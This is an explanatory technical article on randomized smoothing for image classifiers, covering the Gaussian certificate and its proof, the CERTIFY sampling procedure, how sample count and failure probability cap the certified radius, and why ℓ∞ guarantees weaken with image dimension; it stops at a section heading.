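# Randomized smoothing at ImageNet scale: how samples and dimension limit certified robustness

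## What does a smoothing certificate guarantee?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that an image classifier's answer stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the image. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs an existing classifier on each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. If a large enough share of the copies receive that label, a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the answer. The method works with networks of any size, including those that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million images in 1,000 classes.

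An image x is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel in each colour, so d is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 thumbnails and 150,528 for ImageNet images at the usual 224 by 224 pixels. If a neural network labels x correctly, an attacker can usually find a vector δ so small that x + δ looks just like x to a person, but the network labels it incorrectly. Such a δ is called an adversarial perturbation, and it is the kind of alteration that smoothing certificates address.

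Whether a perturbation is small depends on how it is measured. Take a greyscale image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and add δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0). The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any coordinate, here 0.04. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. If the attacker instead brightens all four pixels by 0.04, the ℓ∞ norm stays at 0.04 but the ℓ2 norm rises to 0.08. Both belong to the family of ℓp norms, (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with ℓ∞ as the limit for large p. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the source for most of what follows, gives an example using the usual range of 0 to 255 brightness levels, where an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, 80 levels each in ten pixels, 25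 each in a hundred, or 8 each in a thousand.

### Surviving attacks and proving safety

Most defences are empirical. The designer trains a network to resist perturbations, runs the best known attacks against it, and reports how often it holds. But an attack may fail only because it is a poor attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven of them resisted attack only because they spoiled the gradient, the signal that attack algorithms follow towards a misclassified image, even though such images still existed. Attacks built to work around the spoiled gradient defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts a later evaluation that broke all thirteen of the defences it tested, which dated from 2018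 to 2020. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, has held up best, but it somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

A classifier's true robust radius at an image is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a certification method as one that proves a lower bound on that radius without relying on whether any attack succeeds or fails. This bound is the certified radius. Such a method is sound, since a certified label is stable within the certified radius, but it need not be complete. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, stress that failure to certify an image does not imply that the image is vulnerable.

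### The Gaussian guarantee

Call the ordinary classifier f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns, for an image x, the label that f gives most often to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, drawn independently. Suppose f gives its commonest label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns the same label at x + δ for every δ whose ℓ2 norm is below

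R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With only two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula shrinks to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The radius grows with the noise level and with the margin of the vote. But heavier noise makes the images harder for f to label, which reduces the margin. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may be a network of any design or even a random function.

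### Proof for two labels

Fix x and δ, and let A be the winning label at x. Adding noise to the original image gives a Gaussian cloud centred at x, and adding it to the altered image gives the same cloud centred at x + δ. All we know about f is that it outputs A on at least a fraction p_A of the first cloud, where p_A exceeds ½. The proof has to show that f also outputs A on more than half of the second cloud.

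Imagine that the attacker may design f as well. The attacker must mark out a region of space where f answers A, and this region must hold a share p_A of the first cloud. Within that constraint the attacker wants it to hold as little as possible of the second. At any point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

exp[(2δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ²].

This ratio is the price of including z: how much of the second cloud the attacker gives away for each unit of the first. It depends on z only through δᵀ(z − x), the distance travelled in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. The attacker therefore buys the cheapest points first, starting from the side facing away from δ and stopping when the region holds p_A of the first cloud. The result is a half-space whose flat boundary stands perpendicular to δ:

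S = {z : δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A)}.

No region with the same share of the first cloud as S has a smaller share of the second. Any other such region must leave out part of S and make up the loss with points beyond the boundary. The second cloud's density, relative to the first's, is higher at every point beyond the boundary than at any point inside it, so the exchange can only raise the region's share of the second cloud. This argument is a new use of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

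What remains is to measure S. Along the direction of δ, the first cloud is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations past its centre, which gives the required share p_A. The centre of the second cloud lies a distance ‖δ‖ further along, so the boundary is only Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations past it. The worst possible f thus answers A on the second cloud with probability

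Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

That probability exceeds ½ exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other f gives a probability at least as high, which completes the proof.

With more than two labels, the same reasoning applies to both the winner and a rival. The winner's probability falls at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). The rival's probability rises at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), which happens when its region is a half-space on the far side. The two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ equals the general R.

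### How tight is the radius?

The worst-case f in the proof is a valid classifier that matches the one known fact, label A's share p_A of the vote at x. For any δ longer than R, it gives A less than half the vote at x + δ, so the smoothed label flips. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about f than the class probabilities at x. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) likewise describes the certificate as the tightest possible given only the prediction probability under the chosen noise.

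For a particular f, the certified radius R may equal the true robust radius or be far smaller. If f is a linear classifier with two labels, smoothing leaves it unchanged and R equals the true distance from x to the decision boundary. Cohen and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example, with σ = 1, in which R is much too small. There, f outputs "no" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else. At x = 0 the noise lands in the "yes" region 54% of the time, so the formula certifies a radius of 0.1. But centering the noise anywhere else makes "no" less likely, so the smoothed classifier outputs "yes" everywhere and the true robust radius is infinite.

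Two earlier analyses gave valid but smaller radii for the same classifier. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, introduced the method under the name PixelDP. They took their inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much noise hides one person's record in a database, and treated the pixels as the records. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, improved the bound with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 0.28 with the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues, about 0.95 with that of Li and colleagues, and 1.16 with the tight bound.

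### CERTIFY

The theorem needs p_A, and for a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues call CERTIFY estimates it by sampling:

1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies, by default 100, and take the commonest label as the guess for A.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies, by default 100,000, and count how many receive label A.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α. The default failure probability α is 0.001.
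4. If the lower bound exceeds ½, return label A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because a label chosen for doing well on the first batch will tend to look more probable on those samples than it is. The lower bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability exactly α. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm, because the wrong label has probability at most ½ and so its lower bound will exceed ½ with probability at most α. CERTIFY also sets p_B to 1 minus the lower bound instead of estimating the runner-up's probability separately. This makes little difference in practice, because the samples not classified as A tend to fall in a single other class.

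Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 99,000 of the 100,000 fresh copies "hummingbird". The Clopper–Pearson lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, CERTIFY returns "hummingbird" with a radius of 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.14. With 70,000 votes the radius would fall to about 0.26. With 50,400 votes "hummingbird" still leads, but the lower bound is about 0.499, so CERTIFY abstains. Even a unanimous vote yields a finite radius, because no finite sample can show that p_A equals 1.

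All n noisy copies must stay in the count. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that discarding the copies on which f is unsure and taking the share among the rest can break the guarantee. In their one-dimensional example, the filter keeps only noisy values below −1 or above 1, with a different label on each side. At x = −0.1, the leading label has 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula with σ = 1 gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The guarantee fails because the proof compares the probability of one fixed region under two clouds, whereas the share among the remaining copies also depends on how many remain, and that number changes as the cloud moves. When Khilji and colleagues count the discarded copies in the total, the formula gives exactly 0.1.

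### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − α over the noise draws, g keeps the same label everywhere within a radius that CERTIFY returns. The guarantee applies only to g, so f on its own may still be fragile. It holds even if the attacker knows the network's weights and the image. In practice, however, a vote over a finite number of noise draws approximates g, and the attacker must not know those draws in advance, a condition included in Zargarbashi and colleagues' threat model. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote between the two leading labels is too close. An attacker can therefore force an abstention by bringing the vote near a tie just inside the certified radius, but can only rarely force a wrong answer.

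A certificate does not show that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that it bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different label, whether or not the classifier's label is correct. They imagine a classifier that returns one fixed label with probability 0.75 for every image. At σ = 0.5, the formula would certify every image at a radius of 0.34. An image that an attacker has altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong label.

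The standard score is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at radius r or more. A classifier that is robust but inaccurate therefore scores poorly. Computing the score requires the true labels, so it measures performance on a test set and doesn't guarantee that the prediction for a new image is correct. Published figures are based on the certificates that CERTIFY returns, each of which has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction that turns the count into a proper lower bound. For 500 test images at α = 0.001, it lowers the figure by about one percentage point.

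### Why smoothing reached ImageNet first

Other certification methods analyze the inside of the network. Exact methods determine whether any label-changing perturbation exists, but by 2019 they had reached only networks of about 100,000 activations, far short of an ImageNet classifier. Looser methods track a set of possible values through the network layer by layer, which ties them to particular architectures and lets the error build up with depth. Smoothing needs only the labels that f gives to noisy images, so it treats the network as a black box. Lecuyer and colleagues could take a ready-made ImageNet network, Inception-v3, put a small, separately trained noise-adding network in front of it, and fine-tune Inception-v3 while the small network stayed fixed. The hard part is getting f to label noisy images correctly, which its designers do through ordinary training with the same noise added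 to the training images. However, the guarantee is probabilistic, and each image requires thousands of runs of the network. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales a deterministic alternative to networks of a billion parameters, rejects even a 0.1% error rate for security-critical uses.

### The missing d

The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) does not include the number of dimensions because only the noise along the direction of δ matters in the proof. That noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. At σ = 0.5, the whole noise vector has a typical length of σ√d, which is about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image and 194 on an ImageNet image, but 99,000 votes would certify the same radius of 1.14 on both.

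Cohen and colleagues recognised that this might seem like a weakness of the method, since a fixed ℓ2 radius is less impressive on a larger image. Dimension can also matter in other ways. The base classifier has to recognise an image under the noise, so d may affect how high p_A can go. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit may change every pixel, and the ℓ2 length of such a change grows with the number of pixels. Certification also requires sampling to establish p_A, however high it is.

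## How do sample count and failure probability limit the certified radius?

If f returned "hummingbird" for every possible image, no perturbation could change the smoothed label, so the true robust radius would be infinite. With its default settings, CERTIFY would return a radius of only 3.81σ, solely because it relies on a finite number of samples.

### From votes to a lower bound

The share of votes for label A estimates p_A, but this estimate is often too high. Zargarbashi and colleagues call a statistical correction essential, because without one a certificate may overstate the radius at any finite number of samples. For example, if all 100 of 100 votes went to A, the uncorrected estimate of p_A would be 1 and the radius would be infinite.

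CERTIFY makes the correction with the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of the n fresh copies receive label A, the bound is the value of p that solves

Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α.

The left side is the probability of at least k votes out of n if p_A equals p, and it is below α for every smaller p. The bound can exceed the true p_A only if the vote count falls in an upper tail of its distribution with total probability at most α.

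*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) writes the same bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The two forms agree because each vote can be treated as a uniform random number between 0 and 1 that counts for A if it falls below p. At least k votes go to A exactly when the kth smallest of the n numbers is below p, and that number follows this Beta distribution. A computer can find the quantile directly, without summing thousands of binomial terms.

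*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives an example with n = 2 and α = 0.05. The lower bound on p_A is 0 if neither noisy copy receives label A, 0.025 if one does, and 0.224 if both do. With two samples, the bound therefore cannot exceed 0.224, even if the true p_A is 0.99. If the true p_A is above 0.224, the bound is never wrong, so the procedure is more cautious than the permitted 5% failure probability requires.

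### The sampling limit

When all n copies receive label A, the sum has only one term, pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), so the certified radius cannot exceed

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For large n, the gap between α^(1/n) and 1 is close to ln(1/α)/n, which is 6.9/n at α = 0.001. So after 100,000 unanimous votes, f could still mislabel about 7 in every 100,000 noisy copies. The limit on R is σ times the number of standard deviations at which a Gaussian tail becomes that small.

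No other fixed rule for reading the same votes can do better. Suppose a rule reported some bound L above α^(1/n) after a unanimous vote. Take a classifier whose true p_A lies between α^(1/n) and L. It produces a unanimous vote with probability p_Aⁿ, which is more than α, and every time it does so the rule overstates p_A. The rule would break its own guarantee. (A rule that adds randomness of its own can sometimes report more.)

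The table gives the limit for three failure probabilities. The last, 2 × 10⁻⁸, is 0.001 divided among the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

| Samples n | Best lower bound on p_A, α = 0.001 | Limit, α = 0.001 | Limit, α = 10⁻⁶ | Limit, α = 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 1.13σ | 0.98σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 2.21σ | 2.11σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 2.99σ | 2.92σ |
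| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 3.64σ | 3.57σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 4.19σ | 4.14σ |

Going from 100,000 samples to a million costs ten times as much computation and raises the limit by 14%.

### How many samples a given radius needs

To certify radius R even in the best case, α^(1/n) must be at least Φ(R/σ). Taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient n:

n = ln α / ln Φ(R/σ) ≈ ln(1/α) / (1 − Φ(R/σ)).

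The tail probability 1 − Φ(t) is roughly exp(−t²/2) / (t√(2π)) when t is large. Hence

n ≈ ln(1/α) · √(2π) · (R/σ) · exp(R²/2σ²).

The number of samples required grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the failure probability, but exponentially with the square of the radius. At α = 0.001, the exact formula requires 40 samples for a radius of σ, about 300 for 2σ, 5,100 for 3σ, 218,000 for 4σ, 24 million for 5σ and 7 billion for 6σ. Cohen and colleagues estimated that 4σ requires roughly 10⁵ samples, which is the right order of magnitude but less than half the exact figure. Their ImageNet runs took 110 seconds per image for 100,000 samples. At that speed, certifying one image would take more than seven hours at 5σ and about three months at 6σ.

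The limit is proportional to σ, so raising σ increases it without requiring more samples. A certificate of radius 2.0 requires at least 218,000 samples at σ = 0.5, but as few as 301 at σ = 1. However, heavier noise makes a near-unanimous vote harder to get.

### Votes that are not unanimous

Near the limit, even a few dissenting votes noticeably reduce the certified radius. With 100,000 samples at α = 0.001, one dissenting vote lowers the radius from 3.81σ to 3.74σ. Ten lower it to 3.49σ, a hundred to 3.00σ and a thousand to 2.29σ.

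Further from unanimity, sampling error matters much less. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) approximates the radius that CERTIFY returns on average as

σΦ⁻¹(p_A − z_α√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)),

where z_α is the number of standard deviations that leaves a tail of α, about 3.09 for α = 0.001. If p_A is 0.9, an exact calculation with unlimited samples would give 1.28σ. The approximation falls short of that by about 12% at n = 1,000 and by just over 1% at n = 100,000. For such an image, more samples are nearly worthless, since what holds the radius down is the one noisy copy in ten that f labels differently.

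The approximation breaks down when p_A is so close to 1 that only a few dissenting votes are likely. Voráček notes that the uncertainty in p_A then shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. This faster rate adds little to the certified radius because Φ⁻¹ rises so slowly as its argument approaches 1.

### A stricter failure probability costs little

For a given limit, n is proportional to ln(1/α), so squaring α doubles the number of samples needed. Cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million requires 200,000 samples instead of 100,000. If n stays at 100,000, the limit falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, a loss of under 5%. Raising α also has little effect, since accepting a 10% chance of a wrong certificate would raise the limit only to 4.07σ.

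Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it. They also projected the effect of changing n without drawing new samples, by keeping the label proportions from their 100,000 draws and changing the total in the Clopper–Pearson formula. This overstates the benefit of large n, because an image with 100,000 unanimous votes is assumed to stay unanimous at any larger n.

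A third quantity is the probability of failing to certify an image that is robust at the radius in question. Voráček points out that the standard choice of α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 does not control this probability. For images far from the borderline, it is extremely small, so most of their samples are wasted. Adaptive procedures draw fewer samples for such images.

### Why certified-accuracy curves fall off a cliff

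Published curves of certified accuracy fall gradually as the radius grows, then drop abruptly to zero at the sampling limit. The drop is abrupt because every image with a unanimous vote receives the same maximum radius, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), and images with a few dissenting votes receive radii just below it.

The results of Cohen and colleagues fit the formula. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the limit is 0.95, and certified accuracy is 25% at radius 0.75 but zero at 1.0. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.91, and certified accuracy is 29% at radius 1.5 but zero at 2.0. The summary table near the front of their paper mistakenly lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, but 100,000 samples cannot certify that radius at that σ. The full table in the appendix lists the 19% under σ = 1.

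A sudden drop to zero in certified accuracy marks the largest radius that the sample count can certify, so it isn't evidence that images become vulnerable there. This limit also complicates comparisons between papers. The same smoothed classifier reaches zero at 3.20σ with 10,000 samples and at 3.81σ with 100,000. At σ = 0.5, those radii are 1.60 and 1.91.

### One image or fifty thousand

The failure probability α applies to one image at a time. If CERTIFY runs on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at α = 0.001, the expected number of wrong certificates may be as high as 50. An error probability of at most 0.001 may be acceptable to someone relying on the certificate for one particular image, but claiming that every certificate in the set is right requires a smaller α.

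The simplest way to bound the probability that any of the 50,000 certificates is wrong is to add up their individual failure probabilities, which is called a union bound. If each certificate fails with probability at most 0.001/50,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁸, all 50,000 are correct with probability at least 0.999, whether or not the failures are independent. At n = 100,000, this stricter requirement lowers the maximum certified radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.57σ. Restoring it to 3.81σ would take about 257,000 samples per image.

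Certified accuracy is a weaker claim, since it concerns only how many certificates hold, and it needs no change to the radii at all. Suppose CERTIFY labels Y of m test images correctly and certifies them at radius r. The correction that Cohen and colleagues derived for false certificates then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − ρ, that the true certified accuracy at r is at least

(1/(1 − α)) · [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)].

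The subtracted α accounts for the expected share of false certificates. The last two terms, which shrink as the test set grows, allow for a higher share by chance. With α = ρ = 0.001, the total deduction is about one percentage point for 500 images and about 0.16 points for 50,000. The bound holds at any single radius, but not across a whole curve at once.

For small test sets, the choice of images affects measured certified accuracy more than the noise draws do. Cohen and colleagues certified every hundredth validation image (500 images) and reported 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. If those images behave like a random sample, the standard error of that figure is about 2.2 percentage points, twice the deduction for false certificates.

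### The computing bill

Cohen and colleagues stopped at 500 images because certification takes so much computation. Each certificate took 110 seconds with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, so all 500 took about 15 hours. From the same figure, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Training the network took about three days on four cards of the same type, or 288 GPU-hours, so certifying the full validation set would take more than five times as many GPU-hours as training.

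Newer hardware shortens each run of the network, but standard certification of the full set still takes five billion runs. According to Park and colleagues, so many runs are needed because CERTIFY estimates p_A from scratch for every image. Many researchers reduce n to save computation. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) uses 100,000 samples for most of its models but only 10,000 for its largest, a vision transformer, which lowers the maximum radius it can certify for that model to 3.20σ.

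### Abstaining from a prediction

Returning a label without a radius requires far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure, PREDICT, abstains when a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between the two leading labels. If only two labels receive votes and α = 0.001, the winner needs 67 of 100 votes, about 55% of 1,000, or about 52% of 10,000.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images at n = 100, 4% at n = 1,000 and 1% at n = 10,000. Between n = 100 and n = 10,000, the share of correct answers rose only from 65% to 69%, while the share of incorrect ones rose from 23% to 30%. The smoothed classifier gets most of the images on which PREDICT abstained at n = 100 wrong. A prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds, so a designer who needs only labels can avoid nearly all of the computation that certification requires.

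CERTIFY is stricter than PREDICT because it requires a lower bound on p_A above ½. A label with 40% of the votes and no competitor above 10% would easily pass PREDICT's test but would never receive a certificate.

### The loss from ignoring the runner-up

That gap arises because CERTIFY sets p_B to 1 minus its lower bound on p_A, which shrinks the radius needlessly when many of the 1,000 classes share the remaining votes. Ignoring sampling error, if p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the general formula gives a radius of 0.77σ, but the two-label formula gives only 0.25σ. If p_A falls to 0.4 and p_B stays at 0.1, the general formula still gives 0.51σ, while the two-label formula gives no certificate.

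How often this happens is an empirical matter. Cohen and colleagues' impression that a single rival takes most of the lost votes came from first batches of only 100 copies. When Däubener and colleagues drew 1,000, several labels commonly appeared, on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. They used this first batch to identify a runner-up, which succeeded with statistical confidence in about 30% of cases, and then bounded p_A and p_B separately from the main batch. Where no runner-up stood out, they kept the shortcut. Certified accuracy improved only slightly. (Their first batch can name the wrong runner-up with probability up to α, so a strict accounting allows a total failure probability of 2α. Halving α throughout would fix this at almost no cost.)

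Voráček found a larger effect on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, where separate bounds raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. The heavier noise probably explains much of the difference from Däubener and colleagues, who worked mostly at σ = 0.25 and 0.5. More noise spreads the votes across more classes, which is when the shortcut reduces the certified radius most.

Bounding p_B separately means dividing α between two estimates, and papers disagree on how to divide it. Voráček gives part of α to the lower bound on p_A and the rest to an upper bound for the rival class with the most votes. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) reject this two-way split as invalid and divide α by the number of classes, so that the bounds for all the classes hold simultaneously. Dividing by the number of classes is warranted if the same votes also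 decide which label is A. But if a separate batch has already fixed A, as in CERTIFY, the two-way split is enough. This is because the true runner-up's upper bound falls below p_B with at most its allotted probability, and the rival with the most votes has an upper bound at least as high.

Dividing α by 1,000 reduces the certified radius less than the size of the factor suggests, since it only lowers α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁶. Delattre and colleagues reduce the penalty further by using a first batch of 100 samples to sort the classes into the leader, the runner-up, and a pool of all the others. If the pool outweighs the runner-up, the method moves labels out of the pool. On ImageNet this usually leaves three to five groups, and α is divided among those. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the thousand-way split did well at large radii, the shortcut did better at small ones, and the grouped method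 was a compromise between the two.

None of these refinements raises the sampling limit. After a unanimous vote, another class could still have a probability of nearly 7 in 100,000, the same uncertainty that limits p_A. Splitting α in two lowers the limit slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.79σ at n = 100,000.

### Where the dimension went

Like the radius formula, the sampling limit does not depend on d. For each noisy copy, CERTIFY records only whether f returned label A, regardless of how many coordinates the copy has. The number of copies labeled A follows a binomial distribution that depends only on n and p_A.

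For a given σ and p_A, the number of samples needed to certify a given ℓ2 radius is the same in any dimension d, but each sample takes longer to classify when the image is larger. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, though they also used different networks. An ℓ∞ guarantee of fixed radius needs more samples as d grows, because the ℓ2 radius it requires grows with d, and the sample count grows exponentially with the square of that ℓ2 radius.

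## Why does the guarantee weaken with dimension when every pixel may change?

An ℓ∞ guarantee has to cover small changes to every coordinate at once, and in an ImageNet photograph these can add up to a large ℓ2 length. Brightening every coordinate by 2/255, two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, gives an image that few people could tell from the original, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 3.04. Taking just nine coordinates from zero to full brightness has about the same ℓ2 length.

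### Fitting a cube inside a ball

Let ε be the most that the attacker may change any coordinate, and write η for the noise vector from here on. The longest permitted change moves all d coordinates by exactly ε, up or down. Its ℓ2 length is

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d.

If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the reachable images fill a cube with sides of 2ε. In d dimensions, its corners are ε√d from the original image. A Gaussian certificate covers a ball of radius R around that image, which contains the whole cube only if it reaches the corners. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore converts to an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d.

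For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. For ImageNet, √d is about 388, and the same guarantee requires an ℓ2 radius of 3.04. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a common benchmark, requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet.

A better analysis of the same Gaussian vote would still have to divide by √d, because the ℓ2 radius is tight in every direction, including towards the corners of the cube. Some base classifier with the same p_A therefore has a smoothed label that flips at a corner just beyond distance R. Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 doesn't help either, because every coordinate can still move in at least one direction, so the attacker can always reach some corner.

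The conversion still gives competitive results at CIFAR-10's size. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) trained a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.12 and divided its ℓ2 radii by √d. They certified 62.6% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, compared with 54.0% for the best method without smoothing in their comparison.

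### Where dimension meets the sampling limit

Even if all n noisy copies receive the right label, they certify an ℓ₂ radius of at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). Setting this limit equal to ε√d gives the smallest n that could certify an ℓ∞ radius of ε. The table uses α = 0.001.

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed | Samples at σ = 0.25 | Samples at σ = 0.5 | Samples at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.43 | 165 | 33 | 18 |
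| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 4 × 10¹² | 27,000 | 165 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.52 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 5,900 | 105 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 3.04 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 5,900 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 12.2 | 5 × 10⁵¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹³¹ | 3 × 10³⁴ |

Some figures recur because the sample count depends only on the ratio R/σ, which is now ε√d/σ. Certifying 2/255 at σ = 0.25 takes as many samples as certifying 8/255 at σ = 1. Dimension affects the count only through this ratio, but the effect is drastic. Substituting R = ε√d into the earlier approximation gives

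n ≈ ln(1/α) · √(2π) · (ε√d/σ) · exp(ε²d/2σ²).

With ε and σ fixed, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Doubling the height and width of ImageNet images to 448 pixels while keeping σ = 1 raises the minimum number of samples for ε = 2/255 from 5,900 to 12 billion. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for the smaller images, that many would take about five months per image.

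With the usual 100,000 samples, the largest possible ℓ∞ radius on ImageNet is 3.81σ/388, or about 2.5σ brightness levels. At σ = 0.25, this is 0.63 of a level, so no certificate can cover a one-level change to every coordinate, though one could cover a one-level change to any 59,000 of the 150,528 coordinates. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with as many samples would require σ to be at least 3.2, and pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

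If someone could compute p_A exactly, dimension alone would not rule out any radius. Certifying 8/255 at σ = 1 would require p_A to be within about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ of 1. A base classifier that nearly always gives the same answer could meet that requirement, but no feasible number of samples could confirm that it did.

### Noise that suits the attack

Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 attacks because it spreads equally in all directions. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. This proved true for the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all coordinates.

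Uniform noise, for example, shifts each coordinate by an independent random amount between −b and b. The noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of 2b, and the noisy copies of x + δ fill an identical cube shifted by δ. The worst base classifier predicts A in the part of the first cube that lies outside the second, because those points contribute nothing to A's share of the second cube. A's share can therefore fall by at most the fraction of the first cube that lies outside the second.

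An attacker with an ℓ1 limit does best by putting the whole change into one coordinate. A change of size r leaves an overlap of 1 − r/2b, so the smoothed label cannot change as long as r < 2b(p_A − ½). Dimension does not appear in this radius. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used uniform noise to certify 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ1 radius of 1 and 25% at a radius of 4. Laplace noise, the previous choice for ℓ1, certified 40% and 14% at the same radii.

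Against an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit, the same noise performs terribly. The attacker now shifts the cube by ε in every coordinate, and the overlap shrinks to

(1 − ε/2b)ᵈ.

Even if p_A equals 1, the overlap must exceed ½, so for large d, ε must be below about 1.39b/d. Uniform noise with standard deviation σ has b = √3σ, which makes this limit about 2.4σ/d. On ImageNet at σ = 1, the limit is 0.004 of a brightness level, even with unlimited samples and a perfect base classifier, whereas Gaussian noise reaches 2.5 levels with 100,000 samples.

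### Why independent noise averages out

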